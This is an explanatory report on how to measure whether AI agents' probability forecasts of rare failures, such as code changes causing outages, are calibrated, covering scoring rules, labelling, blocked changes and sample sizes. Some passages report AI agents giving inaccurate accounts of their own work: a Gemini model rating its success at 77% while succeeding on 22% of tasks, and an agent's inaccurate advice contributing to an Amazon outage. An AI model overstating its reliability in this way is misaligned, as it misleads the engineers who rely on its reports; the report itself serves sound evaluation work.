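# Measuring the calibration of AI agents' predictions about rare failures

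## What it means for a failure prediction to be calibrated

People can ask an AI agent how likely an action is to break something before the agent takes it. For example, a coding agent about to merge a change into a shared code base might forecast a 0.2% chance that the change will cause an incident within 14 days. An agent's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often failures occur, so that about two in a thousand of the changes given a 0.2% chance cause an incident in that time. A single change can't show whether the agent is calibrated, because an incident and no incident are both possible at 0.2%. Measuring calibration requires a large set of forecasts, each paired with its outcome.

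Several outages in November 2026 showed why such forecasts would be useful. Three large US banks had failures in one week, and so did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages to botched security patches. AI models were finding flaws quickly, and staff did not always have time to test each fix fully. One software executive told Forlini that the AI "may not know what else breaks when you fix it". A trustworthy forecast would give the probability that a fix would break something else, so staff could focus their testing on the riskiest fixes.

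### Failures and the base rate

Scoring a forecast requires a definition of failure, such as a broken build, a rollback (undoing a change after release) or an outage that users notice. The definition affects the base rate, the share of actions that end in failure. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* that about two in a thousand code changes at Meta cause an outage. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes at Amazon's Prime Video cause incidents. A forecast of 1% is five times the base rate under Meta's definition and a fifth of the base rate under Prime Video's.

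The time limit is also part of the definition. On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one cause was a software fix that had begun rolling out more than three months earlier and had done no visible harm until then. Under a 14-day limit, that fix would have counted as a success.

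A change's code is fixed once it is written, but whether the change fails also depends on load, timing and other changes, and nobody knows all of these at the moment of merging. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the hidden defect in the same outage: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. A "true risk" of 10% therefore means that about one in ten such changes would fail across the range of conditions they may meet.

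### An invented example

In an invented example, a company merges 10,000 changes. The true risk of failure is 10% for 100 of them and 0.1% for the other 9,900. The risky changes produce about 10 failures (100 × 0.10) and the safe ones about 10 more (9,900 × 0.001 = 9.9), for a total of about 20 and a base rate of 0.2%. About half the failures come from changes that a forecaster who knew the true risks would have called safe, because there are so many safe changes.

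Five imaginary agents forecast these changes. The table takes the number of failures to be exactly what the true risks imply, 19.9.

| Agent | Forecast for the 100 risky changes | Forecast for the 9,900 safe changes | Sum of forecasts | Observed/expected ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.2% | 0.2% | 20 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Informed | 10% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
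| Hundredfold too low | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.2 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Backwards | 0.1% | 0.2% | 19.9 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The observed/expected ratio is the number of observed failures divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities. That sum is the expected number of failures, so a hundred forecasts of 10% predict ten failures. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts were too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they were too high. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) calculated the ratio for a cancer-risk model applied to 894 women with ovarian tumours. The ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

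AI agents can miss by much more. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated its chance of success after finishing each task. Its estimates averaged 77%, but it had succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. It therefore predicted a 23% failure rate when the actual rate was 78%, about 3.4 times as high. The model was clearly wrong on average, but failure was the usual outcome on those tasks, so the result does not carry over directly to failures that happen two times in a thousand.

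AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts rank actions that fail above those that do not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen change that failed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen change that did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even the informed agent, which knows every true risk, reaches only 0.75 here, because half the failures occur in changes that were safe by any reasonable judgement. A low AUC can therefore result from unpredictable failures as well as from a poor forecaster.

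### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

The constant agent is calibrated, because it gives every change a 0.2% chance of failing and 0.2% of them fail. But it doesn't help the company decide which changes to look at more closely. If the company can review 100 of its 10,000 changes by hand, it has to pick them at random, and those 100 will contain 0.2 failures on average. The 100 changes that the informed agent ranks highest will contain about 10 failures. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe the policy equivalent to random review in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a study of code changes at Meta: blocking a random X% of changes catches X% of the severe faults, on average.

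The agent whose forecasts are a hundred times too low has the opposite fault. It ranks the changes exactly as the informed agent does, and AUC depends only on ranking, so the two agents have the same AUC even though this one forecasts a one-in-ten risk as one in a thousand. Anyone who believes that forecast will merge the change.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of solar-flare forecasts. Those from the Korean Space Weather Agency were well calibrated but discriminated worst of the four, while those from Trinity College Dublin discriminated better but were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration can have large consequences even when two models discriminate almost equally well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two models of heart-disease risk on two million British patients. The model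 with an AUC of 0.776 overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% cut-off it would have selected 206 in every 1,000 men for treatment. The well-calibrated model, with an AUC of 0.771, would have selected 110.

Better calibration in AI agents has not reliably come with better discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks, a set of customer-service tasks and GAIA, a set of general research and tool-use tasks. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

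An agent can also be right on average without being calibrated. The backwards agent in the table has a ratio of exactly 1, yet it rates the risky changes as the safer ones. Of the 100 changes to which it gives a 0.1% risk, ten fail. Its small overestimates on the other 9,900 changes cancel out its large underestimates on these 100. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) distinguish levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast match the overall rate. Moderate calibration requires a match at each forecast value, so that among patients given a 10% risk, 10 in 100 have the event. This is the usual meaning of calibration and the one that matters for an agent's forecasts. Strong calibration, which they call utopian, requires a match for every combination of characteristics that the forecaster can see. The constant agent is moderately calibrated, but it is not strongly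 calibrated if something visible in the code separates the payments edits from the rest.

### Why accuracy is uninformative

The most familiar measure of a predictor is accuracy, the share of its predictions that turn out right. To compute it from probabilities, people usually count a forecast above 50% as a prediction of failure and one below 50% as a prediction of no failure. None of the five agents ever goes above 50%, so each predicts "no failure" all 10,000 times and is right 99.8% of the time, including the backwards agent and the one that never looks at the code.

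Suppose the company lowers the cut-off so that the informed agent's 10% forecasts count as predictions of failure. The agent now catches 10 failures, raises 90 false alarms and misses the 10 failures among the safe changes. Its accuracy falls to 99.0%, below that of the agent that always answers 0%.

Meteorologists have known about this problem since 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 regions. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* lists 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 of them and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes occurred that he had not forecast. Overall, he was right 96.6% of the time, and a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, all of which the constant forecast would have missed.

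### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A useful score should be best, on average, when a forecaster reports its true belief. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average.

Suppose an agent believes a change has a 10% chance of failing. The Brier score penalizes its forecast by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with failure counting as 1 and no failure as 0. If the agent states 10%, its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If it states 0% or 20%, its expected penalty is 0.10. The agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes.

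If the penalty is the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, then for a change with a 10% risk of failure, stating 10% gives an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while stating 0% gives only 0.10. Training or selecting an agent on this penalty therefore rewards it for answering 0% for every change with a risk below 50%, which for rare failures means nearly every change. Van Calster and colleagues class this measure as improper in their 2024 overview. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that accuracy with a 50% cut-off is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls, so an honest forecast of 10% scores the same as 0%.

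### What rarity makes difficult

Even with sound definitions, rare failures provide little data. In the invented example, 10,000 changes yield about 20 failures, and only about 10 of those come from the risky group, whose features an agent would have to learn to recognise. A sample of 1,000 typical changes has a 13% to 14% chance of containing no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where 2,000 runs of a model typically contained no failures, too few to estimate the rate. The number of runs needed to measure a failure rate to a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the rate, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs.

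With so few failures, chance alone can make a good forecaster look bad or a bad one look good. If the informed agent faced many batches of 10,000 changes like the one above, about 19 in 20 would contain between 12 and 28 failures, giving observed/expected ratios from 0.6 to 1.4 even though every forecast was exactly right. Among the 100 changes to which it gives a 10% chance of failure, anywhere from 5 to 16 failures would be unremarkable. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 events for a precise calibration curve, a plot of observed rates against forecasts. At a base rate of 0.2%, it would take about 100,000 changes to observe 200 failures.

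The two kinds of error also differ greatly in their consequences. A false alarm may lead to an hour of extra testing, while a missed failure may lead to an outage like Amazon's in March 2026, which blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers for six hours, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recounts. (Amazon said that only one of that week's incidents involved AI tools directly, and blamed an engineer who had acted on an agent's inaccurate advice.) Microsoft's November outage reached 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

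Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution costs $200 and always works, and that a failure costs $20,000. The precaution is then worth taking whenever the risk is above the decision threshold of 1%, which is the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. Applying the precaution to the 100 risky changes costs $20,000 and prevents about $200,000 of damage, even though 90 of the 100 alarms are false. The constant agent and the agent whose forecasts are a hundred times too low never forecast a risk above 1%, so a company that relied on either would take no precautions and bear the whole loss.

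False alarms can still do enough harm to discredit a forecaster. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended the Army's tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

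## Recording predictions and outcomes so that they can be scored

A company that wants to score an agent's forecasts has to define failure, set the time limit and decide the rules for assigning blame before the agent makes its first forecast. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the outcomes can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

### Defining the failure and its time limit

Two people who look at the same incident should be able to agree on whether it counts as a failure. According to Abreu and colleagues, engineers at Meta report a "site event" when a product's core function has broken with no workaround, when customers have sent numerous critical reports of the same issue, or when there is an important problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing.

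A company can also ask for a forecast at each of several severity levels. For example, an agent might give a change a 1% chance of causing any incident and a 0.1% chance of causing an outage that users notice. The company must then score each forecast against outcomes at the same severity level. If it compared these outage forecasts with all incidents, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an observed/expected ratio of 10. If each level is defined as "this severe or worse", the company can also catch some errors before it knows the outcomes, because an agent must be wrong if it gives an outage a higher chance than an incident of any kind.

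The time limit, or outcome window, needs a starting point as well as a length. If code merges on one Monday and reaches users the next, a 14-day window that starts at merging covers only seven days of use. A longer window catches more delayed faults, such as the one in the Exchange Online fix that did no visible harm for three months. But it also postpones scoring and gives other changes more time to cause incidents that may be wrongly attributed to the change being forecast. A company can ask for two forecasts, one for 14 days and one for 90, and score the first while it waits for the second.

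### Attributing incidents to changes

When something breaks, dozens of recent changes may be possible causes. At Meta, experts in the affected area review every site event and identify the trigger, which is sometimes a hardware failure or a network outage. Abreu and colleagues write that almost all other published work instead infers the responsible change from later fixes, which makes its labels noisier.

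Some incidents have more than one cause. Liu and colleagues study only outages that reviewers can attribute to a single merged change, which keeps the labels unambiguous but leaves out outages that two changes cause together. Another option is to count a failure for every change without which the incident would not have happened. Microsoft's November outage would then count against both the faulty fix and the rerouting of Teams traffic. Two failures from the same incident are correlated, however, so they carry less information than failures from two separate incidents.

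The people who decide which change caused a failure should not see the agent's forecasts. If they do, they may look first at the change that the agent rated riskiest, and the agent will then appear to discriminate better than it does.

Even a few wrong labels matter at a base rate of 0.2%. Take the invented company from earlier, which merged 10,000 changes and had 20 failures. If it wrongly blames one in a thousand of its harmless changes, it adds 10 false failures to the 20 real ones, and a perfectly calibrated agent gets an observed/expected ratio of 1.5. If it wrongly blames one in a hundred, it adds 100 false failures and the ratio rises to 6. Overlooking real failures distorts the count much less. If the company misses a fifth of them, 16 remain and the ratio is 0.8. In general, if *b* is the true base rate, *m* the share of failures that the company misses and *f* the share of harmless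 changes that it wrongly blames, then

recorded failure rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*.

When *b* is 0.002, the second term is almost equal to *f*, so a false-label rate of only 0.2% doubles the apparent base rate.

Automated labelling can easily be worse than that. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that used search to look up the outcomes of forecasting questions. A system that mislabelled harmless changes at those rates would add 100 to 500 false failures to the company's 20 real ones.

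Labeling errors can also make inaccurate forecasts score better than accurate ones. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, changes with a true risk of 0.2% are labeled as failures about 1.2% of the time, so an agent trained on those labels learns to forecast six times the true risk. Paleka and colleagues work out a related case for the log score, which penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 1% of labels are flipped, they find that a forecaster who never goes below about 2% or above about 98% scores better than one who always states the true probability.

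When reviewers blame the wrong change for a real incident, the total number of failures is still correct, so the error doesn't show up in the observed/expected ratio. Suppose reviewers blame safe changes for 3 of the 10 failures that risky changes caused. The risky group then appears to fail 7% of the time instead of 10%, and the informed agent appears to overestimate the risk.

Checking every recorded failure by hand is practical because there are only a few dozen. Unrecorded failures are harder to find. A random sample of 500 apparent successes would probably contain none, so it is more efficient to start from incidents with no known cause and trace them back to their source.

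### Asking for probabilities below 1%

The agent should state each prediction as a numerical probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to words that express likelihood, so an agent and a reviewer may mean different things by the same word.

Whole percentages from 0 to 100 are too coarse for this purpose, because the lowest value above zero is 1%, five times the base rate. Models also do not use most of that scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

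Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20. That may be good advice for quiz questions, which their models got right 68% to 81% of the time, but each step on such a scale is worth five percentage points. For rare failures, the scale has to be finer at the bottom. Three formats can do this:

- **"1 in X".** The agent fills in the X, so a risk of 0.2% is 1 in 500.
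- **A count out of a fixed number.** The agent estimates how many of 10,000 similar changes would fail. The answer for a 0.2% risk is 20.
- **Log-odds.** This is the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. In base 10, a 2% risk is about −1.7, a 0.2% risk about −2.7 and a 0.02% risk about −3.7, so each tenfold reduction in risk lowers the number by about one.

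Readers of the forecasts will probably find the fixed count easiest. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for probabilities below 1%, expected frequencies may work better than percentages. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers may see 1 in 700 as a bigger risk than 1 in 500. The company can collect the forecast in one format and convert it for display.

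The format in which people state a probability can also change their answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, also surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer in percentages was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The examples may account for some of this difference, since the institute changed both the examples and the format.

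Language models may or may not be as sensitive to this choice, but they handle unfamiliar scales badly. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave 21% of its ratings clearly outside the range. It is therefore sensible to try several formats on the same changes, then pick one and keep its wording fixed.

The question should ask for the chance of failure directly. An agent asked for the chance of success may say 99% only because it is a familiar number, and that answer implies a 1% chance of failure. Models may also lean towards one kind of outcome. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 inverted pairs of scenarios and found that 14 favoured positive outcomes, while two Anthropic models favoured negative ones.

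Instead of asking the model for a number, an evaluator can sample it many times and count how often it predicts failure, but a model that predicts failure in 0.2% of samples has an 82% chance of never doing so in 100 tries. The evaluator can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. For Meta's risk scores, Abreu and colleagues trained a model to answer 0 or 1 and used the probabilities of those two answers, because they considered scores written out by the model unreliable. Reading the probabilities avoids the rounding, but the resulting scores still need a calibration check.

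There is little evidence on how accurate models' very small probabilities are. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models seemed reasonably well calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance of happening, but that range includes forecasts of both 0.2% and 8%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested forecasts of 1,367 events and found that the average gap between strong models' probabilities and the observed frequencies was typically five percentage points or less. An error of five percentage points would be small for an election forecast, but it is 25 times the base rate of outages at Meta. Neither result shows whether changes that a model gives a 0.2% chance of failing actually fail two times in a thousand.

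### Storing forecasts and waiting for outcomes

The company should store each forecast before anyone can know the outcome, in a log that nobody can edit later. Each entry should record the exact version of the change, the time, the wording of the question and the version of the agent. If the author revises the change, the new version needs its own forecast. Otherwise the company may score a warning about faulty code against the outcome of the corrected code.

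Asking an agent about old changes whose outcomes are already known saves time, but information about the outcomes can leak into such tests, as Paleka and colleagues describe. Models sometimes have information about events after their stated training cutoff, and searches restricted by date can return pages that have since changed. One search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. A code repository has similar leaks, since a later commit may undo the change and a bug report may name it.

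Live forecasts avoid these leaks, but the company has to wait for each outcome window to close. Until then, a change that hasn't failed is incomplete and should not count as a success. Suppose a company merges 100 changes a day with a base rate of 0.2%, uses a 14-day window and checks its record after 28 days. Of its 2,800 changes, 5.6 should eventually fail. If failures are spread evenly over the window, all 2.8 expected failures among the older 1,400 changes have occurred, but only 1.4 of the 2.8 among the newer 1,400. Counting the incomplete changes as successes gives 4.2 observed failures against 5.6 expected, a ratio of 0.75, even if the agent's forecasts are exactly right.

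The company makes the opposite error if it leaves out open cases only when they have not failed. The record then contains 4.2 failures among about 1,401 changes, a rate of 0.3%. The company avoids both errors by scoring only changes whose full window has passed, including those that failed early. Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend using only forecasting questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed. In 2025, for example, a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could only have the answer "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

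Sometimes observation ends before the prediction window does. If a team replaces a change on its third day for unrelated reasons, nobody will learn whether it would have failed by day 14. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use for patients who leave a trial early, can still use the three days of observation.

### When a high forecast blocks the change

Acting on forecasts removes some of the evidence needed to test them. At Meta, a change that scores above the threshold can't merge unless its author reduces the risk, a restricted period ends or a manager grants an exception. If the change never merges, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

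Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would miss trial or commit another crime if released, but they can't observe this for defendants a judge has detained. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lenders have the same difficulty with applicants they reject.

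In the invented example, suppose the company blocks all 100 risky changes, which the informed agent rated at 10%. This prevents about 10 of the 20 expected failures, but it also leaves no outcomes for those changes, so the company can't check whether 10% was a better estimate than 5% or 90%. Entering the blocked changes as successes would make the agent's observed/expected ratio 0.5, as if it had predicted twice as many failures as it should have.

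*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes scoring only the merged changes as the naive solution. This can bias the results because the merged changes are not a random sample. All 9,900 have the same forecast of 0.1%, so the informed agent's AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.5 even though its forecasts have not changed.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. If the company blocks every change above a threshold, it has no merged changes above that threshold to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*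 (2026) relies on strict overlap, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Managers' exceptions don't reliably provide this, because managers may approve a change for reasons missing from the record, such as extra testing.

The company can create overlap by letting some risky changes through at random. Suppose it randomly picks 20 of the 100 and merges them as if the agent had raised no alarm. Each one represents five risky changes, so the company multiplies the number of failures among them by 5. It expects 2 failures, which would give an estimate of 10 for all 100 changes. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions.

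A single estimate can still be far off. The number of failures among the 20 has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.34, and multiplying by 5 raises this to 6.7. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 fails, which would make the estimate zero. The table shows how letting more changes through would improve the estimate and what it would cost, assuming as before that a failure costs $20,000 and the precaution, here blocking the change, costs $200.

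| Risky changes let through | Weight on each | Failures expected among them | Standard deviation of the estimate | Expected net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | no estimate | $0 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 6.7 | $36,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 | $90,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 | $180,000 |

Repeating the 20-change draw over ten batches of 10,000 changes would give an estimate of about 100 failures with a standard deviation of 21. That is precise enough to detect an agent whose high forecasts are wrong by a factor of two, but it would result in about 20 real failures.

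This risk may be acceptable when a failure does little damage and is easy to reverse, as with a broken build or a fault in an internal tool, but not when a change could delete customers' data, expose private information or stop payments. A company can set a different chance of passing for each type of change, as long as it records that chance and weights each merged change by the inverse of that chance. It can't test the agent's forecasts this way for types of change that have no chance of passing. Engineers must not be able to veto individual draws, because the changes they allow through would no longer be a random sample.

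For dangerous changes, the company can run the blocked code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. If the agent acts over many steps, testers can also restart it from a saved state. A sandbox reveals faults in the code itself but can miss those that depend on real traffic, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage. A staged release, which sends the change to a small share of users first, tests it under real conditions and limits the damage, but may miss a fault that appears only under full load. The company should therefore record a failure in a sandbox or a first stage as a different event from an outage.

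Expert judgement is another substitute for an unobserved outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment decisions prevent doctors from observing whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' guesses, separately from predictions for patients whose outcomes are certain. Engineers could likewise judge whether a blocked change would have failed, though they might miss the same problems as the agent.

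### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast can affect the outcome even if the change still merges. Suppose reviewers see the informed agent's 10% forecasts, examine those 100 changes more closely and fix 7 of the 10 faults that would have caused failures. Only 3 changes fail, so the observed/expected ratio in that group is 0.3. The agent looks far too pessimistic, although its forecasts were right for the code it saw. A low forecast can have the opposite effect if reviewers skip a change they would otherwise have checked.

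Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. To measure their accuracy, the company can hide the forecasts for a random half of the changes and review those changes as usual. About 5 of the 50 risky changes with hidden forecasts should fail, compared with 1.5 of the 50 with visible forecasts. The hidden half tests the agent's calibration, and the difference between the halves shows how many failures the warnings prevent. Hiding a warning about a serious fault raises the same ethical problem as letting a blocked change through, so the same limits apply.

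Asking for a prediction may also change how the agent behaves. An agent that has to state a risk before finishing its work might go back and add tests, so the company should ask at the same point every time, preferably once the code is final.

### Keeping agent versions apart

Companies replace their agents often, and combining the records of several versions can hide errors in all of them. Suppose one version handles 5,000 changes and forecasts a 0.1% chance of failure for each, while its successor handles another 5,000 and forecasts 0.3%. If 10 changes fail in each group, the first version has an observed/expected ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 0.67. The combined record has 20 failures against 20 expected, so its ratio is 1.

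Versions can differ this much because models do not all make the same errors. *OptimismBench* found that bias varied 4.7 times as much between models as between question languages. The best way to obtain a probability can also differ between models. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), probabilities from repeated sampling were better calibrated than stated ones for GPT-4.1-mini but worse calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano.

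A new prompt or new tools can also change an agent's forecasts, so the log should record each update as a new version. The drawback is that each update divides an already small number of failures among more versions.

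## How many predictions and failures are needed

The precision of a calibration estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the record contains. If about 5% of changes cause incidents, as at Prime Video, a company would need about 1,900 predictions to measure an agent's observed/expected ratio to within roughly 20%. At Meta's rate of two outages per thousand changes, it would need about 49,900. Either record would contain about 100 failures.

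### When nothing has failed

A record with no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. If every change has the same risk *p*, the chance that *n* changes in a row cause no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had more than 30 patients. After 500 changes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, three times the rate of outages at Meta. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 changes without a failure.

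Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that did not occur in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Each subgroup has its own, smaller *n*, so if only 100 of the 1,500 clean changes edited payment code, the limit for payment changes is 3%. The article also warns that using the limit to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest plausible rate, so it should not replace the agent's forecast.

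A company that plans on seeing no failures will often see at least one. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, half the limit the company hopes to prove, the chance of 1,500 changes without a failure is only 22%. One failure raises the number of changes needed to about 2,400, and two raise it to about 3,150.

Lower forecasts take more failure-free changes to confirm. To show that changes given a 0.01% chance of failure fail no more often than that, a company needs 30,000 of them without a failure. Forecasts that are too high are easier to refute. If an agent's forecasts add up to 3 expected failures and nothing fails, the forecasts were probably too high, because calibrated forecasts with that total would be followed by no failures only about 5% of the time.

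### Planning for a given precision

Once failures occur, the company can estimate the observed/expected ratio and put an interval around it. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for the number of predictions this takes. If *b* is the base rate and SE is the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, then

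*n* = (1 − *b*) / (*b* × SE²).

The formula follows from the chance variation in the number of failures. Among *n* independent changes, the number of failures has a mean of *nb* and a standard deviation of √(*nb*(1 − *b*)). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a relative error of √((1 − *b*)/(*nb*)), which is approximately the standard error of the logarithm. When failures are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures.

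On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 0.5 are equally large errors. To get a 95% interval, the company divides the observed ratio by *e*^(1.96 × SE) for the lower end and multiplies it by the same factor for the upper end. The table applies the formula to a base rate of 0.2%, for an agent with an observed ratio of 1 at a company that merges 100 changes a day.

| Standard error | Failures | Predictions | 95% interval for the ratio | Days of merging |
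|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,996 | 0.38 to 2.66 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5,544 | 0.56 to 1.80 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 12,475 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 49,900 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 499 |
| 0.05 | 399 | 199,600 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 1,996 |

If the agent's forecasts average 0.2%, a standard error of 0.2 means the true failure rate is probably between 0.14% and 0.30%. A standard error of 0.1 narrows this to between 0.16% and 0.24%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many failures, and so four times as many days. A company that wants to observe 100 failures has to keep the same version of its agent for 16 months, or find failures some other way. The intervals in the first row or two are rough because the formula's approximation is poor for so few failures.

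The company also has to guess the base rate before it starts. If it plans for 0.2% and the real rate is 0.1%, its 49,900 predictions will yield only 50 failures and a standard error of 0.14. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) shows how to account for this kind of uncertainty when calculating a sample size. For one clinical model, the method of Riley and colleagues required 1,056 participants. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs, and requiring assurance that the study would reach its target precision, raised this to 1,181. A simpler safeguard is for the company to fix the number of failures in advance and collect predictions until it reaches that number, and it should not stop early because the ratio looks good.

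Some outcomes will never be known, so the plan should also include extra predictions. If the company expects to lose 5% of outcomes, it should divide 49,900 by 0.95 and plan for about 52,500 predictions. The larger sample restores the lost precision but does not remove bias from blocked changes or wrong labels.

### Detecting a forecast that is half the true risk

Often the company only wants to know whether an agent is seriously wrong. Suppose an agent gives every change a 0.1% chance of failure when the true risk is 0.2%. The company uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, so it raises an alarm if the probability of seeing at least as many failures as it observed would be 5% or less were the 0.1% forecast correct. The number of failures among many independent, low-risk changes approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures.

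With 1,000 changes, the agent's forecasts add up to one failure. Even if the forecasts were right, three or more failures would occur 8% of the time, so the company needs at least four to conclude that the forecasts are too low. The true expected number is two, which gives a 14% chance of four or more failures, so the company will miss the error about six times in seven. The next table repeats the calculation for larger samples.

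| Predictions | Failures expected from the forecasts | Failures expected from the true risk | Failures that trigger the alarm | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% |

Statisticians call the last column the power of the test, and many studies aim for 80%. Detecting a twofold error with that power takes roughly 10,000 predictions. Larger errors need fewer predictions. If the agent forecasts 0.02%, a tenth of the true risk, 3,000 predictions give a 94% chance of detecting the error.

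Overestimates of risk can be impossible to detect in a small sample. Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.2% risk of failure each time, but the true risk is 0.1%. Over 1,000 predictions, the expected number of failures under the forecasts is two. If the forecasts were correct, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing no failures, so even a record with none would not be unusual enough to flag the forecasts as too high. With 10,000 predictions, the chance of detecting this error is 79%.

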